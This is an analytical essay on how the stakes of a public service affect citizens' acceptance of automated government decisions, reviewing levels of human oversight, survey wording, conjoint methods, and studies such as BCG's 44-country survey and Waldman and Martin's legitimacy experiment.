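# How the stakes of a public service affect citizens' acceptance of automated decisions

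## The question and how acceptance is measured

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software to prepare or make legally binding decisions about individual people and firms, such as granting unemployment benefit or refusing permission to build a house. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) traces accounts of partly automated social security schemes in the United Kingdom back to 1991, and accounts of Dutch systems that handled minor traffic offences and student grants without an official back to 2002. Much of this software applies fixed rules, while newer systems also learn patterns from past cases. Researchers who ask citizens about these systems often call them all artificial intelligence (AI).

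A common claim is that citizens accept less autonomy in automated decision systems as the stakes rise. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human. The stakes are how much the person affected could lose from a wrong decision and how hard the loss is to reverse. Issuing a resident's parking permit is routine processing, in which the office applies the same rules to many similar applications and an error does little harm and is easy to correct. An assessment for a welfare benefit is a high-impact decision, one that affects income, liberty, residence, health or care. If the claim holds, most people would let a computer issue the permit but want an official to decide on the benefit. Some laws, including Canada's, are already based on this idea and require more human involvement at higher levels of impact. The claim is hard to test because "autonomy", "stakes" and "acceptance" can each mean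 several things.

### The steps of autonomy

Roehl describes automation as a continuum. At the low end, the system collects data and presents them to an official. Further along, it also suggests a decision, and at the high end it decides without an official. For questions about oversight, it helps to divide the high end further by when a human looks at the case. In a hypothetical example, a warehouse worker with an injured back claims a sickness benefit. Under the rules, the decision depends on her past wages, a medical certificate and a judgement on whether she could do lighter work.

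| Step | What the system does with her application | What an official does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers data | Fetches her wage records and certificate and shows them on one screen | Reads the file, decides and writes the reasons |
| Recommends | Also proposes a refusal, on the ground that she could do lighter work | Decides, with the proposal in view |
| Decides with official sign-off | Drafts the refusal and holds it in a queue | Approves or changes it before it goes out |
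| Decides, with human review on request | Sends the refusal | Looks at the file only if she objects |
| Decides alone | Sends the refusal | Nothing, even if she objects |

When a human is in the loop, an official must act before an automated output takes effect. Sign-off is the most minimal form of this arrangement. Terminology varies, and *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses "human-over-the-loop" for a similar arrangement, in which a nurse must approve or override a model's assessment of a patient's eligibility for emergency care before it takes effect.

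The largest change for the applicant is between sign-off and review on request. If an official does nothing, her case stays open under sign-off, but under review on request she stays refused unless she notices the mistake, understands it and complains, all while ill and short of money. Even so, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a right to have a human review the decision afterwards is among the most common safeguards in laws on solely automated decisions.

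Real services combine automated and human steps. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four policy areas in Denmark, including illness benefits in two municipalities, which make roughly 40,000 such decisions a year. In illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, the systems made 70 to 80 per cent of decisions with no official involved. When a case called for judgement or lacked essential data, the system suggested the next procedural steps to an official, who carried them out and returned the case to the system. A survey question about whether "AI should decide on benefits" fits such a service poorly, because a respondent may accept automated decisions for most applicants but not all.

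### What "risk" can mean

People who call a decision risky may mean any of five things, two of which, severity and reversibility, together make up the stakes. For example, a wrongly refused parking permit might cost a driver £60 in parking charges before the council corrects the mistake, while a wrongly refused sickness benefit might cost a claimant £1,200 over three months. The council can settle the first case by refunding the £60, but back payment of the £1,200 may come too late for a claimant who has lost her flat in the meantime.

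The chance of error is separate from both. If each system wrongly refuses 5 per cent of applicants, the average loss per applicant is £3 for the permit and £60 for the benefit. If the benefit system wrongly refuses only one applicant in 400, its average loss also falls to £3. Someone who still objects only to the benefit system is reacting to something other than the average loss, perhaps to how much each wrongly refused applicant loses.

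Discretion is the freedom that rules leave an official to judge individual cases. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) takes the idea from Michael Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucrats, the officials who put policy into practice in complex and uncertain situations. It counts weighing competing values as part of discretion. The amount of discretion can vary within one service. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) told some respondents that parking permits depended on location and that the council had limited discretion. They told others that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities and that the council had a large amount of discretion. The two descriptions also differ in their stakes, since a carer who cannot park near a dependent relative loses more than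 an ordinary resident does.

Lastly, a wrong refusal harms the claimant, while a wrong payment costs the public money, at least until the agency asks for it back. Survey respondents are often affected by neither. Horvath and colleagues chose parking permits and work visas partly because respondents might apply for a parking permit themselves but would not apply for a work visa.

A parking permit and a welfare assessment usually differ in all five respects at once. A wrong welfare decision does more harm and takes longer to repair. The decision also leaves more to judgement, seems harder for a machine to get right and affects people with fewer means to contest it. If respondents accept an automated decision on the permit but not on the benefit, any of these differences could be the cause, and so could habit. Putri and Syahrina (2026) compare policy sectors and find stronger automation where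 work is highly standardised and more human involvement in welfare, administration and the courts, so a respondent who wants an official to decide on welfare may be describing the service she knows.

The Danish cases suggest that these features can vary separately. Illness benefits affect people's income, yet Roehl and Crompvoets rate the field low in professional complexity, their term for disagreement among those involved about what causes what, and a rule-based system makes most of the decisions. They rate property valuation very high on the same scale, but a system also decides most of the roughly 1.7 million cases a year. In work retention, which helps people return to work after long illness, officials handle every case. Isolating the effect of stakes requires contrasts of this kind, such as two benefits under equally strict rules, one worth £20 a month and the other £800.

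### Two reasons for wanting a human

One reason for wanting an official involved is that the decision will be better. An official may notice that the wage record belongs to someone with the same name, or that the "lighter work" on offer involves lifting boxes. Similarly, Roehl notes that an authority required by statute to consider individual circumstances may not leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines. The other reason is respect. Horvath and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which people see human involvement as necessary to protect the dignity of those a rule affects. On this view, a person whose livelihood is in question is owed a hearing from someone who can understand what she says, even if the hearing changes nothing.

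The two reasons call for different oversight. If the aim is better outcomes, officials should spend their time where they correct the most errors. They never need to meet the claimant, and the case for involving them weakens as the software improves. If the aim is respect, the software's accuracy does not settle whether officials are needed. For that purpose, an official who silently approves a queue of drafts adds nothing of value, however many mistakes he catches. Claimants would need a conversation, and reasons that a named person takes responsibility for.

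It is difficult to tell from what people say whether they want a human official for accuracy or to be treated as a person. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 participants use a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and to apply for social housing. Each participant met one of three arrangements: AI alone, AI under human supervision, or a human with AI advice. The questionnaires showed no significant effects, but with about 14 people per arrangement, the study could easily have missed moderate ones. In interviews, participants asked for oversight that was more than symbolic. They wanted dialogue before the decision to explain their circumstances, and after it to make an appeal easier. Either reason could explain these requests, because a conversation treats the applicant as a person and also adds facts to the file. A better test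 would fix the error rate, tell respondents what it is and see whether they still want the official, although some will not believe the figure.

### Acceptance, trust, fairness and legitimacy

Acceptance here means a person's agreement that a given use of AI is appropriate for a given service, which is how Horvath and colleagues measure it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, instead treats acceptance as willingness to use AI. The two meanings are nearly the same for a music app, because people who object to it can choose another, but a welfare claimant has no other office to go to, so she will use a system even if she thinks it should not decide her case.

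Trust is an attitude of positive expectation held by someone who is vulnerable to being let down. Biały and colleagues take these three elements (attitude, positive expectation and vulnerability) from an earlier review of 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions, which found that many of the papers defined trust incompletely or not at all. It can also be unclear whom or what people are trusting. In medicine, *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) concludes that people's views of whether automated decisions are helpful and fair depend more on confidence in the professional who uses the system than on trust in the technology. People's answers about a benefits algorithm may likewise reflect their confidence in the benefits office.

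Perceived procedural fairness is how fair people consider the criteria and the way the authority applies them, regardless of the result. In practice, the result also affects these judgements. Biały and colleagues report a 2020 American experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, even if it was described as biased against a particular group. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority was entitled to decide in the way it did. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists legality, reasons, transparency, participation and review as requirements for legal legitimacy, as well as accuracy. The injured warehouse worker could think software appropriate for sickness benefits in general and consider the criteria fair, yet distrust this particular system and believe that only an official was entitled to refuse her.

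These judgements can also move in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which respondents read short descriptions of public services run either by people or with AI. Even a favourable description of the AI lowered respondents' sense of control, which a survey measuring only approval would have missed.

### What the methods can show

Nearly 60 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and 12.4 per cent were survey experiments. An opinion survey with a good sample can estimate how many people in a country object to automated benefit decisions, and repeated surveys can track how that number changes. But an opinion survey cannot show which feature of the decisions people object to, because the question covers the service as a whole.

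A vignette experiment randomly assigns people to read descriptions that differ in chosen details, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from those details. But one detail often implies others. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto illustrate this in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* with a study that varied an immigrant's face, name and country of origin in a news story. Readers may infer education, language or religion from each of these, and the design cannot show which inference affected their answers. Swapping "parking permit" for "sickness benefit" in a vignette raises the same problem. Changing a single word avoids it but tests only one thing at a time.

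In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary at random and independently, so researchers can estimate the effects of many features at once and compare them on one scale. But each choice shows only which option a respondent prefers. Horvath and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019, and they print a sample pair of systems for work visas. The two systems differ in cost, developer, accuracy and openness, but the algorithm makes 100 per cent of the decision in both. A respondent who opposed any use of algorithms in visa decisions still had to choose one. The researchers therefore also asked respondents to rate the fairness of each system on a seven-point scale, which allowed them to give both a low rating. A more important limit for the question of stakes is that the experiment randomised the features of the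 system but kept the service fixed within each task, so a gap between the visa and parking results could reflect any difference between the two services, including but not limited to their stakes.

Researchers usually report conjoint results as average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one feature changes from its reference level, averaged over all combinations of the other features. In an invented example, respondents compare sickness benefit systems that vary in two features, and each cell gives the share of times they chose that kind of system over the one shown beside it.

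| | 10 errors in 100 | 1 error in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review on request | 30% | 60% |
| Official signs off | 46% | 64% |

Sign-off adds 16 points when the system is error-prone and 4 when it is accurate. Both error rates appear equally often, so the AMCE of sign-off is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 percentage points. The AMCE of the lower error rate is (30 + 18) / 2 = 24 points. Accuracy therefore mattered more than sign-off over the range shown, though a narrower range, say from 2 errors to 1, would probably have produced a smaller effect for accuracy. The average for sign-off also hides the difference between 16 and 4 points, which is the most informative part of the table. A wish for better outcomes would explain why sign-off matters much less when errors are rare. The remaining 4 points could reflect respect, or doubt about the stated error rate.

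An AMCE of 10 points does not mean that most people want sign-off. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, because it gives weight to how strongly people feel. Suppose that 60 respondents in 100 always choose the more accurate system and, when accuracy is equal, prefer the one without sign-off. The other 40 always choose sign-off first and use accuracy only to break a tie. With the four kinds of system above, sign-off lowers the chance of being chosen by 25 points among the 60 and raises it by 50 points among the 40. The AMCE is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × 50 = +5 points in favour of sign-off, although most of these respondents would rather do without it. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an AMCE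 near zero shows only a weak average effect, and that the feature may still matter a good deal in particular combinations. If the split in the example were two to one, the AMCE of sign-off would be exactly zero, even though every respondent would still have a preference about it.

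## What people say in large surveys

In July 2026 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises governments on adopting digital technology, published a survey on AI in public services that covered 44 countries. In *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026) urge governments to adopt AI without delay. The survey had 48,500 respondents (BCG, 2026), all of whom answered online and described themselves as regular internet users. It therefore misses people who rarely go online, probably including some who depend most on a benefits office. The report does not give fieldwork dates or the full wording of its questions, but its charts show the answer options.

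### Simple and complex services

BCG asked respondents which mix of AI and human staff they preferred in government services. The table shows their answers as percentages, excluding the few who did not know.

| Preferred arrangement | Middle East and Africa | Americas | Asia-Pacific | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for simple and complex services | 33 | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| AI for simple services, humans for complex ones | 45 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
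| Humans for both, with AI support | 16 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Humans only | 4 | 10 | 8 | 13 |

According to BCG, 65 per cent of all respondents want a human involved and 22 per cent accept full autonomy. The 65 per cent combines the second and third rows and leaves out people who want humans only, about 9 per cent on average across the 44 countries. Including them, roughly three-quarters want a human involved in complex services.

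BCG also counts the people in the second row in a figure that sounds more favourable to AI. It reports that 78 per cent of respondents in the Middle East and Africa are open to direct AI involvement, which is the sum of the first two rows. The same sum for all 44 countries is about two-thirds. "Two-thirds want a human involved" and "two-thirds would let AI handle simple services" are therefore both fair summaries of the same answers, and many people are in both groups.

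These answers fit the claim that people accept less autonomy as the stakes rise, but they do not test it, because the answer options mention only complexity. BCG (2026) nevertheless wrote in a press release that people want oversight particularly when decisions become "more complex or consequential". A dispute over which of two councils should collect £30 in tax may be complex with little at stake, while a pension that stops because someone mistyped a date of birth is a simple case that could leave the pensioner unable to pay her rent. The survey does not show whether people who chose "humans for complex services" would also want a human to handle the pension case.

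In every region the most popular answer is to split the work between AI and humans, chosen by 40 to 46 per cent of respondents. The other answers vary more by region. Full autonomy is about twice as popular in the Middle East and Africa as in Europe, and Europeans are three times as likely to want humans only. Part of this gap may come from the samples, since regular internet users in Kenya or Nigeria are probably less typical of their country than those in Denmark. Regional attitudes also change quickly. In the Middle East and Africa, the share of respondents who think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell by 9 percentage points in two years, to 50 per cent, while in the Americas it rose by 5 points, to 35 per cent.

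BCG also asked how comfortable people were with AI doing each of nine tasks. Comfort was highest for chatbots and similar assistants, at 66 per cent, and lowest for automated decisions to grant approval or access to public services, at 52 per cent. This gap is consistent with the claim about stakes, but it could also reflect autonomy, because a chatbot that gives information has less of it than a system that makes decisions. The item on decisions also covers services with very different stakes, from fishing licences to disability benefits.

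In one exception to this pattern, 63 per cent were comfortable with AI that detects fraud, for example in benefit claims, and follows up automatically. The stakes are high, because a claimant who is wrongly flagged can lose her income. Carrasco and colleagues describe a European child benefit scheme that falsely accused tens of thousands of families. Respondents may have pictured the system catching guilty people, or thought of themselves as taxpayers.

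### How wording moves the figures

The same BCG respondents gave very different answers about automated decision-making depending on how BCG worded the question. Just over half were comfortable with automated decisions to "grant" access, which doesn't cover refusals, but only 22 per cent chose AI for both simple and complex services. Survey results in the United Kingdom vary even more.

Appian, which sells software for automating office processes, published *Is UK Public Sector Maximising the Impact of AI?* in February 2026, with results from 1,000 UK adults. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* covers a 2026 survey of UK consumers by the consultancy EY. In October 2026, the law firm Burges Salmon and a pensions administrator published a survey of 1,690 members of UK pension schemes, who are not a national sample.

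| Source | What people judged | Share comfortable or in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Carrasco and colleagues | Automated decisions to grant approval or access to public services | 52% |
| Appian | AI choosing cases for tax or benefit checks without human oversight | 40% |
| Carrasco and colleagues | AI for both simple and complex services | 22% |
| ITPro | Fully autonomous AI | 14% |
| Burges Salmon | AI making pension decisions about them without human review | 2% |

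The stakes may explain some of this range. A pension decision affects income for the rest of a person's life, while a tax check may have no consequences. But the pension question was also the only one to ask about decisions on the respondent's own case. In the version with human oversight, it also gave hesitant members the option of saying they might be comfortable in the future. Just over 46 per cent chose that option, and only 23 per cent were comfortable now. Adding a human before the decision took effect raised current comfort by about 21 points.

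All of these organisations have something to sell, but not all of them benefit only from reporting high acceptance. Vendors gain if the public seems ready for automation. EY and Burges Salmon advise clients on how to govern AI, so they can also gain if consumers and pension members are worried.

### Complex tasks in the United Kingdom and Japan

Academic researchers have also found lower support for AI in complex tasks. For *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI in "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). The researchers analysed 987 complete responses from the United Kingdom and 2,157 from Japan.

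British respondents' average support for AI was 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. The Japanese averages were 3.08 and 2.75. Pickering and colleagues describe people in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine work, which seems generous for the United Kingdom, where even the average for simple tasks was below the midpoint. Support differed about as much between the two countries as between simple and complex tasks.

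The wording could have lowered all four averages. Pickering and colleagues introduced both items as "uses of AI in politics", which might have made respondents think of a machine making policy rather than processing forms. They also let respondents decide what counts as complex, and they acknowledge that people may have had different tasks in mind.

### From traffic tickets to prison sentences

Asking people to judge specific decisions helps show whether support falls as the stakes rise. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 100 uses of AI from 589 people in the United States. The sample matched the population on sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 uses, so each use received about 70 ratings. Participants first ticked which of five qualities applied to each use, such as "risky" or "reduces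 accountability", and then rated how acceptable it was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Six of the uses are especially relevant to public decisions.

| Use of AI, as worded | Mean acceptability | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to triage patients in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 46% |
| Using AI to automatically issue traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 52% |
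| Using AI to determine eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Allowing AI to serve as judges in small claims | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Relying on AI to decide asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Allowing AI to determine criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |

Acceptance falls in the order that rising stakes would predict, from traffic tickets to benefits, asylum and sentencing, but the drops are very uneven. The drop from tickets to benefits is only 0.11 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8, which would be ordinary on such a scale, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 0.6 points between two uses with 70 ratings each. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that Americans find automated benefit decisions less acceptable than automated traffic tickets. On the same assumption, the 1.17-point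 drop from benefits to asylum is too large to be due to chance.

Respondents may not see a benefit decision as high-stakes. Fewer of them called it risky than said the same of traffic tickets, even though losing a benefit usually costs far more than a ticket. People who have never claimed a benefit may find it hard to imagine the loss, and a national average can hide a gap between claimants and everyone else.

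Acceptance did not follow the stakes in emergency triage and small claims. Triage decides who sees a doctor first, and a mistake can be fatal, yet respondents found AI as acceptable there as for traffic tickets. A small claims case involves a limited sum of money, but respondents rated an AI judge almost as badly as AI in asylum cases. The same share of respondents, 68 per cent, called AI risky in triage and in small claims. They may have accepted it more readily in triage because triage sorts patients whom staff will go on to treat, while a judge settles a dispute between two people who each expect a hearing.

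The wording also changes with the stakes. The descriptions of the three highest-scoring uses begin with "using AI", and those of the three lowest-scoring begin with "allowing" or "relying on" it. Sentencing is the only one of the six described as happening "without human review". Sentencing that a judge had to approve would probably have scored higher, and a benefit refusal that no official sees might have scored lower. Some of the drop in scores is therefore probably due to the AI's autonomy rather than the stakes.

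Eriksson and colleagues also fitted a model that uses the five qualities to predict how acceptable people find each use of AI by organisations. The model predicts that sentencing will score about 2.2 points below benefit eligibility (the actual gap is 1.7). Risk accounts for about 0.7 points of the predicted gap, and the share of people who called the use unnatural accounts for 0.8. Dishonesty, a lack of benefit and reduced accountability make up the rest. "Risky" is an imperfect measure of stakes, since it also covers the chance of error, but the breakdown suggests that people's objections to an AI judge go well beyond how much a defendant could lose.

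### Trust in government and familiarity with AI

Trust in government and familiarity with AI could also explain why answers differ. Pickering and colleagues measured trust in government on a seven-point scale. In the United Kingdom, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.13 points more support for AI in simple tasks and 0.10 more in complex ones, after controlling for age, education, sex, political position, trust in other people and willingness to take risks. A respondent who scored 5 on trust would support AI in simple tasks about 0.4 points more than one who scored 2, a difference almost as large as the British gap in support between simple and complex tasks. In Japan, the association was weaker for simple tasks and about the same for complex ones.

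However, trust cannot explain the gap between simple and complex tasks, because the same people rated both and trust mainly shifts their two ratings up or down together. It also explains little of the difference between the countries. Japanese respondents scored about half a point higher on trust in government, which by these estimates would raise their support for AI by less than 0.1 points. The actual difference was 0.36 points for simple tasks and 0.52 for complex ones.

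Opinions of AI predicted support better. In the United Kingdom, each additional point of agreement, again out of seven, that AI has many beneficial applications was associated with 0.36 more points of support for its use in simple tasks. Adding this question and two others about AI to the British model roughly halved the estimated effect of trust in government. But a strong link is unsurprising, because believing that AI is beneficial and supporting its use in public administration are nearly the same opinion.

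People who trust an institution are not always comfortable with how it uses AI. Appian's *NHS Tops Public Trust Rankings for AI Use* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of UK adults trust the National Health Service to use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent for central government. Yet only 40 per cent were comfortable with AI analysing scans without human oversight, the same share as for AI choosing which tax and benefit cases to check. Perhaps the higher stakes in medicine offset the higher trust in the health service. The survey cannot test this explanation, because the two questions differ in both task and institution.

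Few people are familiar with the government's use of AI, even when they are familiar with AI itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) presents a survey of 3,513 UK residents, carried out for the institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen ran the survey in November 2024 (*How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*), using a panel recruited by random selection, which represents the population better than a panel that people sign up for. Only 18 per cent knew that AI was in use for welfare benefits, while 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars (Say, 2025, *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). Most people who answer a question about AI in welfare are therefore probably forming an opinion as they read it, so its wording could influence them a lot.

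People who know AI better tend to accept more of it. In the BCG survey, 9 per cent of people with no experience of AI thought the benefits of government AI outweighed the risks, compared with 59 per cent of self-described experts. Eriksson and colleagues found a much weaker link. In their American sample, the correlation between experience with AI and acceptance was 0.22, so differences in experience account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in acceptance. Across the 100 uses, acceptance was also higher for those that people had encountered more often. The effects of familiarity and stakes are therefore hard to separate, because respondents reported more experience of AI in traffic tickets and benefits than in asylum and sentencing.

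Familiarity probably does little to cause acceptance. People who like AI use it more, which would also produce a correlation between use and acceptance. According to BCG, the share of people who use AI at least weekly rose by 26 percentage points in two years, to 64 per cent. If use reliably created acceptance, attitudes should have improved almost everywhere, but they barely changed in Europe and Asia-Pacific and became less favourable in the Middle East and Africa. BCG also found that self-described experts were more cautious than advanced users about letting AI act for them. EY found that the most frequent AI users in the United Kingdom were the most concerned about it.

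Other British evidence suggests that knowledge of a specific use matters more than general exposure. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* concludes from earlier surveys that people are more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing cancer risk. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes transcripts and meeting summaries for social workers. After discussing it, 74 per cent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Social care decisions can have serious consequences, but this tool only prepares notes for the social worker. Workshop participants also learn much more about a tool than survey respondents do, so the 74 per cent figure does not estimate public opinion.

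### Asking about oversight without its cost

Most of these surveys ask whether people want a human involved without mentioning the drawbacks. Respondents then have little reason to say no, because a human check sounds like extra protection and they can imagine an attentive official who has time to read the whole file.

Human checks take officials' time. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 sickness benefit applications a year and a proper check takes half an hour. The checks would take 25,000 hours a year, the work of about 17 full-time officials if each spends 1,500 hours a year on them. At £45,000 per official, the agency would pay £765,000 a year, or about £15 per application. If it hired nobody, applicants would wait longer. A respondent who wants a human check might change her mind if it meant waiting five weeks for her first payment rather than one. She might also want to know how many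 mistakes the officials would catch, since a check that catches almost none is poor value even at £15.

When Appian asked UK adults what they hoped to gain from AI in public services, the most common answer, at 35 per cent, was faster service and shorter waits. Respondents did not have to choose between faster service and a human check.

Demand for human review looks weaker when people have to choose between safeguards. BCG asked respondents which two of six safeguards would most increase their trust in government use of AI. About a third picked an appeal with human review, and similar shares picked public performance reports and regular independent audits. Each safeguard would also have received a third if everyone had picked two at random. This question did not mention any drawbacks either, and it asked about trust rather than what people are owed. But it shows how much a figure such as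 65 per cent depends on respondents not having to choose between human involvement and other safeguards.

In a UK survey that Think Digital Partners reported in December 2025, the Centre for Collective Intelligence asked what should matter more in deciding whether to deploy AI. Of the respondents, 46 per cent chose public support and 18 per cent chose saving money. Many people may therefore be willing to see the state spend more on a service that the public accepts. But the question did not specify an amount, and respondents did not have to wait longer for a payment because of their answer.

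## Experiments that vary the importance of the decision and the human's share in it

Americans' low ratings of AI in criminal sentencing could reflect either the kind of decision or the absence of human review, because the survey item mentioned both. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) varied the decision and the oversight separately in an experiment covering five kinds of public decision in the United States.

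The researchers recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The article gives no fieldwork dates. Each of 294 respondents rated 30 short descriptions in which a computer program made a decision, giving 8,820 ratings. Another 305 people rated similar descriptions in which "a group of individuals" decided instead. The researchers randomly varied the decision, the source of the data and the share of decisions that were wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent. For the computer program, they also varied whether the organisation hired a privacy professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program made it, or did neither.

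A respondent might have read about a program that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending for a parole board. A review had found that 40 per cent of the decisions kept the wrong prisoner in prison, and the organisation told citizens that a program made the decisions. In the next description, the program might have chosen which potholes to repair, with 10 per cent of its choices wrong and an overseer in place. After each description, respondents moved a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The slider ran from −100 to 100, but respondents did not see the numbers.

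To measure importance, Waldman and Martin first asked 400 people how critical each decision was to someone's life. This measure is close to severity but does not cover whether the decision can be reversed.

About half of the respondents who rated the computer program were under 35, and only eight were 65 or older, the age at which most Americans qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance in one of the five decisions. Respondents spent only about 20 seconds on each description. The researchers did not aim for a nationally representative sample, so the differences between ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves.

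### Important decisions by humans also lost legitimacy

The table shows how important people considered each decision and how its legitimacy compared with that of pothole repairs. The last column shows how much an overseer added to the legitimacy of the computer program's decisions, compared with only notifying citizens.

| Decision | Importance | Legitimacy relative to potholes, program decides | Legitimacy relative to potholes, people decide | Gain from an overseer |
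|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to repair | −8 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| How to allocate school funds | 42 | −9.6 | −7.3 | 8.7 |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | 42 | −7.5 | −2.5 | 16.8 |
| Which health services a patient gets | 67 | −13.3 | −12.0 | 12.7 |
| Who leaves prison early | 66 | −13.6 | −9.8 | 19.0 |

Waldman and Martin had predicted that automated decisions would seem less legitimate as their importance rose. The third column supports this prediction, but the fourth shows much the same pattern when people decide. Perceived legitimacy falls further for the computer program than for people, by 5.1 points for police patrols, 3.7 for parole, 2.3 for school funds and 1.3 for health services on a 200-point scale. The article does not report whether these differences are statistically significant.

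Human decisions may have lost legitimacy because every description said that at least one decision in ten was wrong, and keeping the wrong person in prison that often is hard to defend, whoever decides. If people accept less autonomy as the stakes rise, the gap in ratings between the program and the human group should widen as decisions become more important. It widened only slightly, so these ratings alone are weak evidence for the claim.

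Across all the descriptions, the program and the human group had almost the same average score, about −7 and −9. The data source partly explains why the human group did not score higher. In some descriptions, the information came from people's online browsing, which lowered the human group's score by 22.8 points and the program's by 8.3. Assuming the two data sources appeared equally often, the human group would have scored about 6 points higher than the program when the data came from records gathered for the purpose. This comparison is more relevant to a benefits office, which normally works from such records.

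### Where an overseer made the most difference

Waldman and Martin call the overseer a human in the loop, but their wording does not require anyone to act before a decision takes effect. A privacy professional who oversees decisions might approve each one, audit a sample or only check how the program handles personal data. The study's results therefore apply to a looser kind of oversight than official sign-off.

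Across all five decisions, an overseer added 11.1 points compared with notice alone. The gain was 19 points for parole but too small to distinguish from zero for potholes. The gains for parole, police patrols and health services were significantly larger than the gain for potholes. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that an overseer would help less for more important decisions.

In parole decisions, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the program's legitimacy by 11.1 points. Adding the overseer therefore raised legitimacy about as much as cutting the error rate by 17 percentage points, say from 40 to 23 per cent. For potholes, it had the same effect as a cut of about 2 percentage points. This result supports the claim about stakes better than the ratings of importance do, because it shows that people value human involvement more in some decisions than in others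 even when the oversight is described in the same words.

But the gain does not rise steadily with importance. People considered school funds and police patrols equally important, yet the overseer added about twice as much for patrols. Patrols also gained more than health services, which people considered more important. Perhaps people want more oversight when the state polices or punishes than when it distributes help. Within each of these two kinds of decision, the more important one gained more, so the stakes may also have a separate effect. With only five decisions, this is little more than a guess. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 4.5 points for the difference between two gains, so the 8-point difference between patrols and school funds could be due to chance.

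When an overseer was present, the type of decision no longer had a statistically significant effect on legitimacy. Waldman and Martin conclude that respondents stopped distinguishing between important and unimportant decisions. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because only about a third of the ratings involved an overseer, and a smaller sample makes real differences harder to detect. They also report only that every p-value was above 0.03, so some may have been below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Oversight clearly narrowed the differences but may not have removed them.

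### Oversight when errors are frequent

Errors greatly reduced legitimacy. The program's average score fell from 17.7 when 10 per cent of its decisions were wrong to about zero at 20 per cent and −25.6 at 50 per cent. For each additional 10 percentage points of error, the program's score fell by 10.8 points and the human group's by 14.8, so respondents judged human mistakes more harshly.

Errors did not reduce legitimacy more when the decision was important. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered legitimacy by 12.1 points for potholes and 11.1 for parole, and the differences between the five decisions were not significant. This is hard to explain by stakes, because respondents who were weighing the expected harm would be expected to object far more to extra errors in parole, where a wrong decision does more damage to the person affected. They may instead have treated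 the error rate as a measure of competence, since a program that repairs the wrong pothole half the time is bad at its job even if nobody is badly hurt.

Waldman and Martin also say that an overseer raises legitimacy even when decisions are likely to contain significant errors, but they did not publish a direct test of this. They report how the overseer's effect varied between decisions but not how it varied with the error rate, and the 11.1 points are an average over error rates from 10 to 50 per cent.

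If an overseer raised the score by the same amount at every error rate, a program with an overseer would keep a positive score until somewhere between 30 and 40 per cent of its decisions were wrong. At 50 per cent it would score about −10, compared with about −45 for a program with neither an overseer nor notice to citizens. But the overseer's effect could shrink as errors become more common, because the overseer would seem to be failing, or grow, because there would be more to correct. The researchers could check this with their existing data, which should include nearly 600 ratings for each combination of error rate and oversight.

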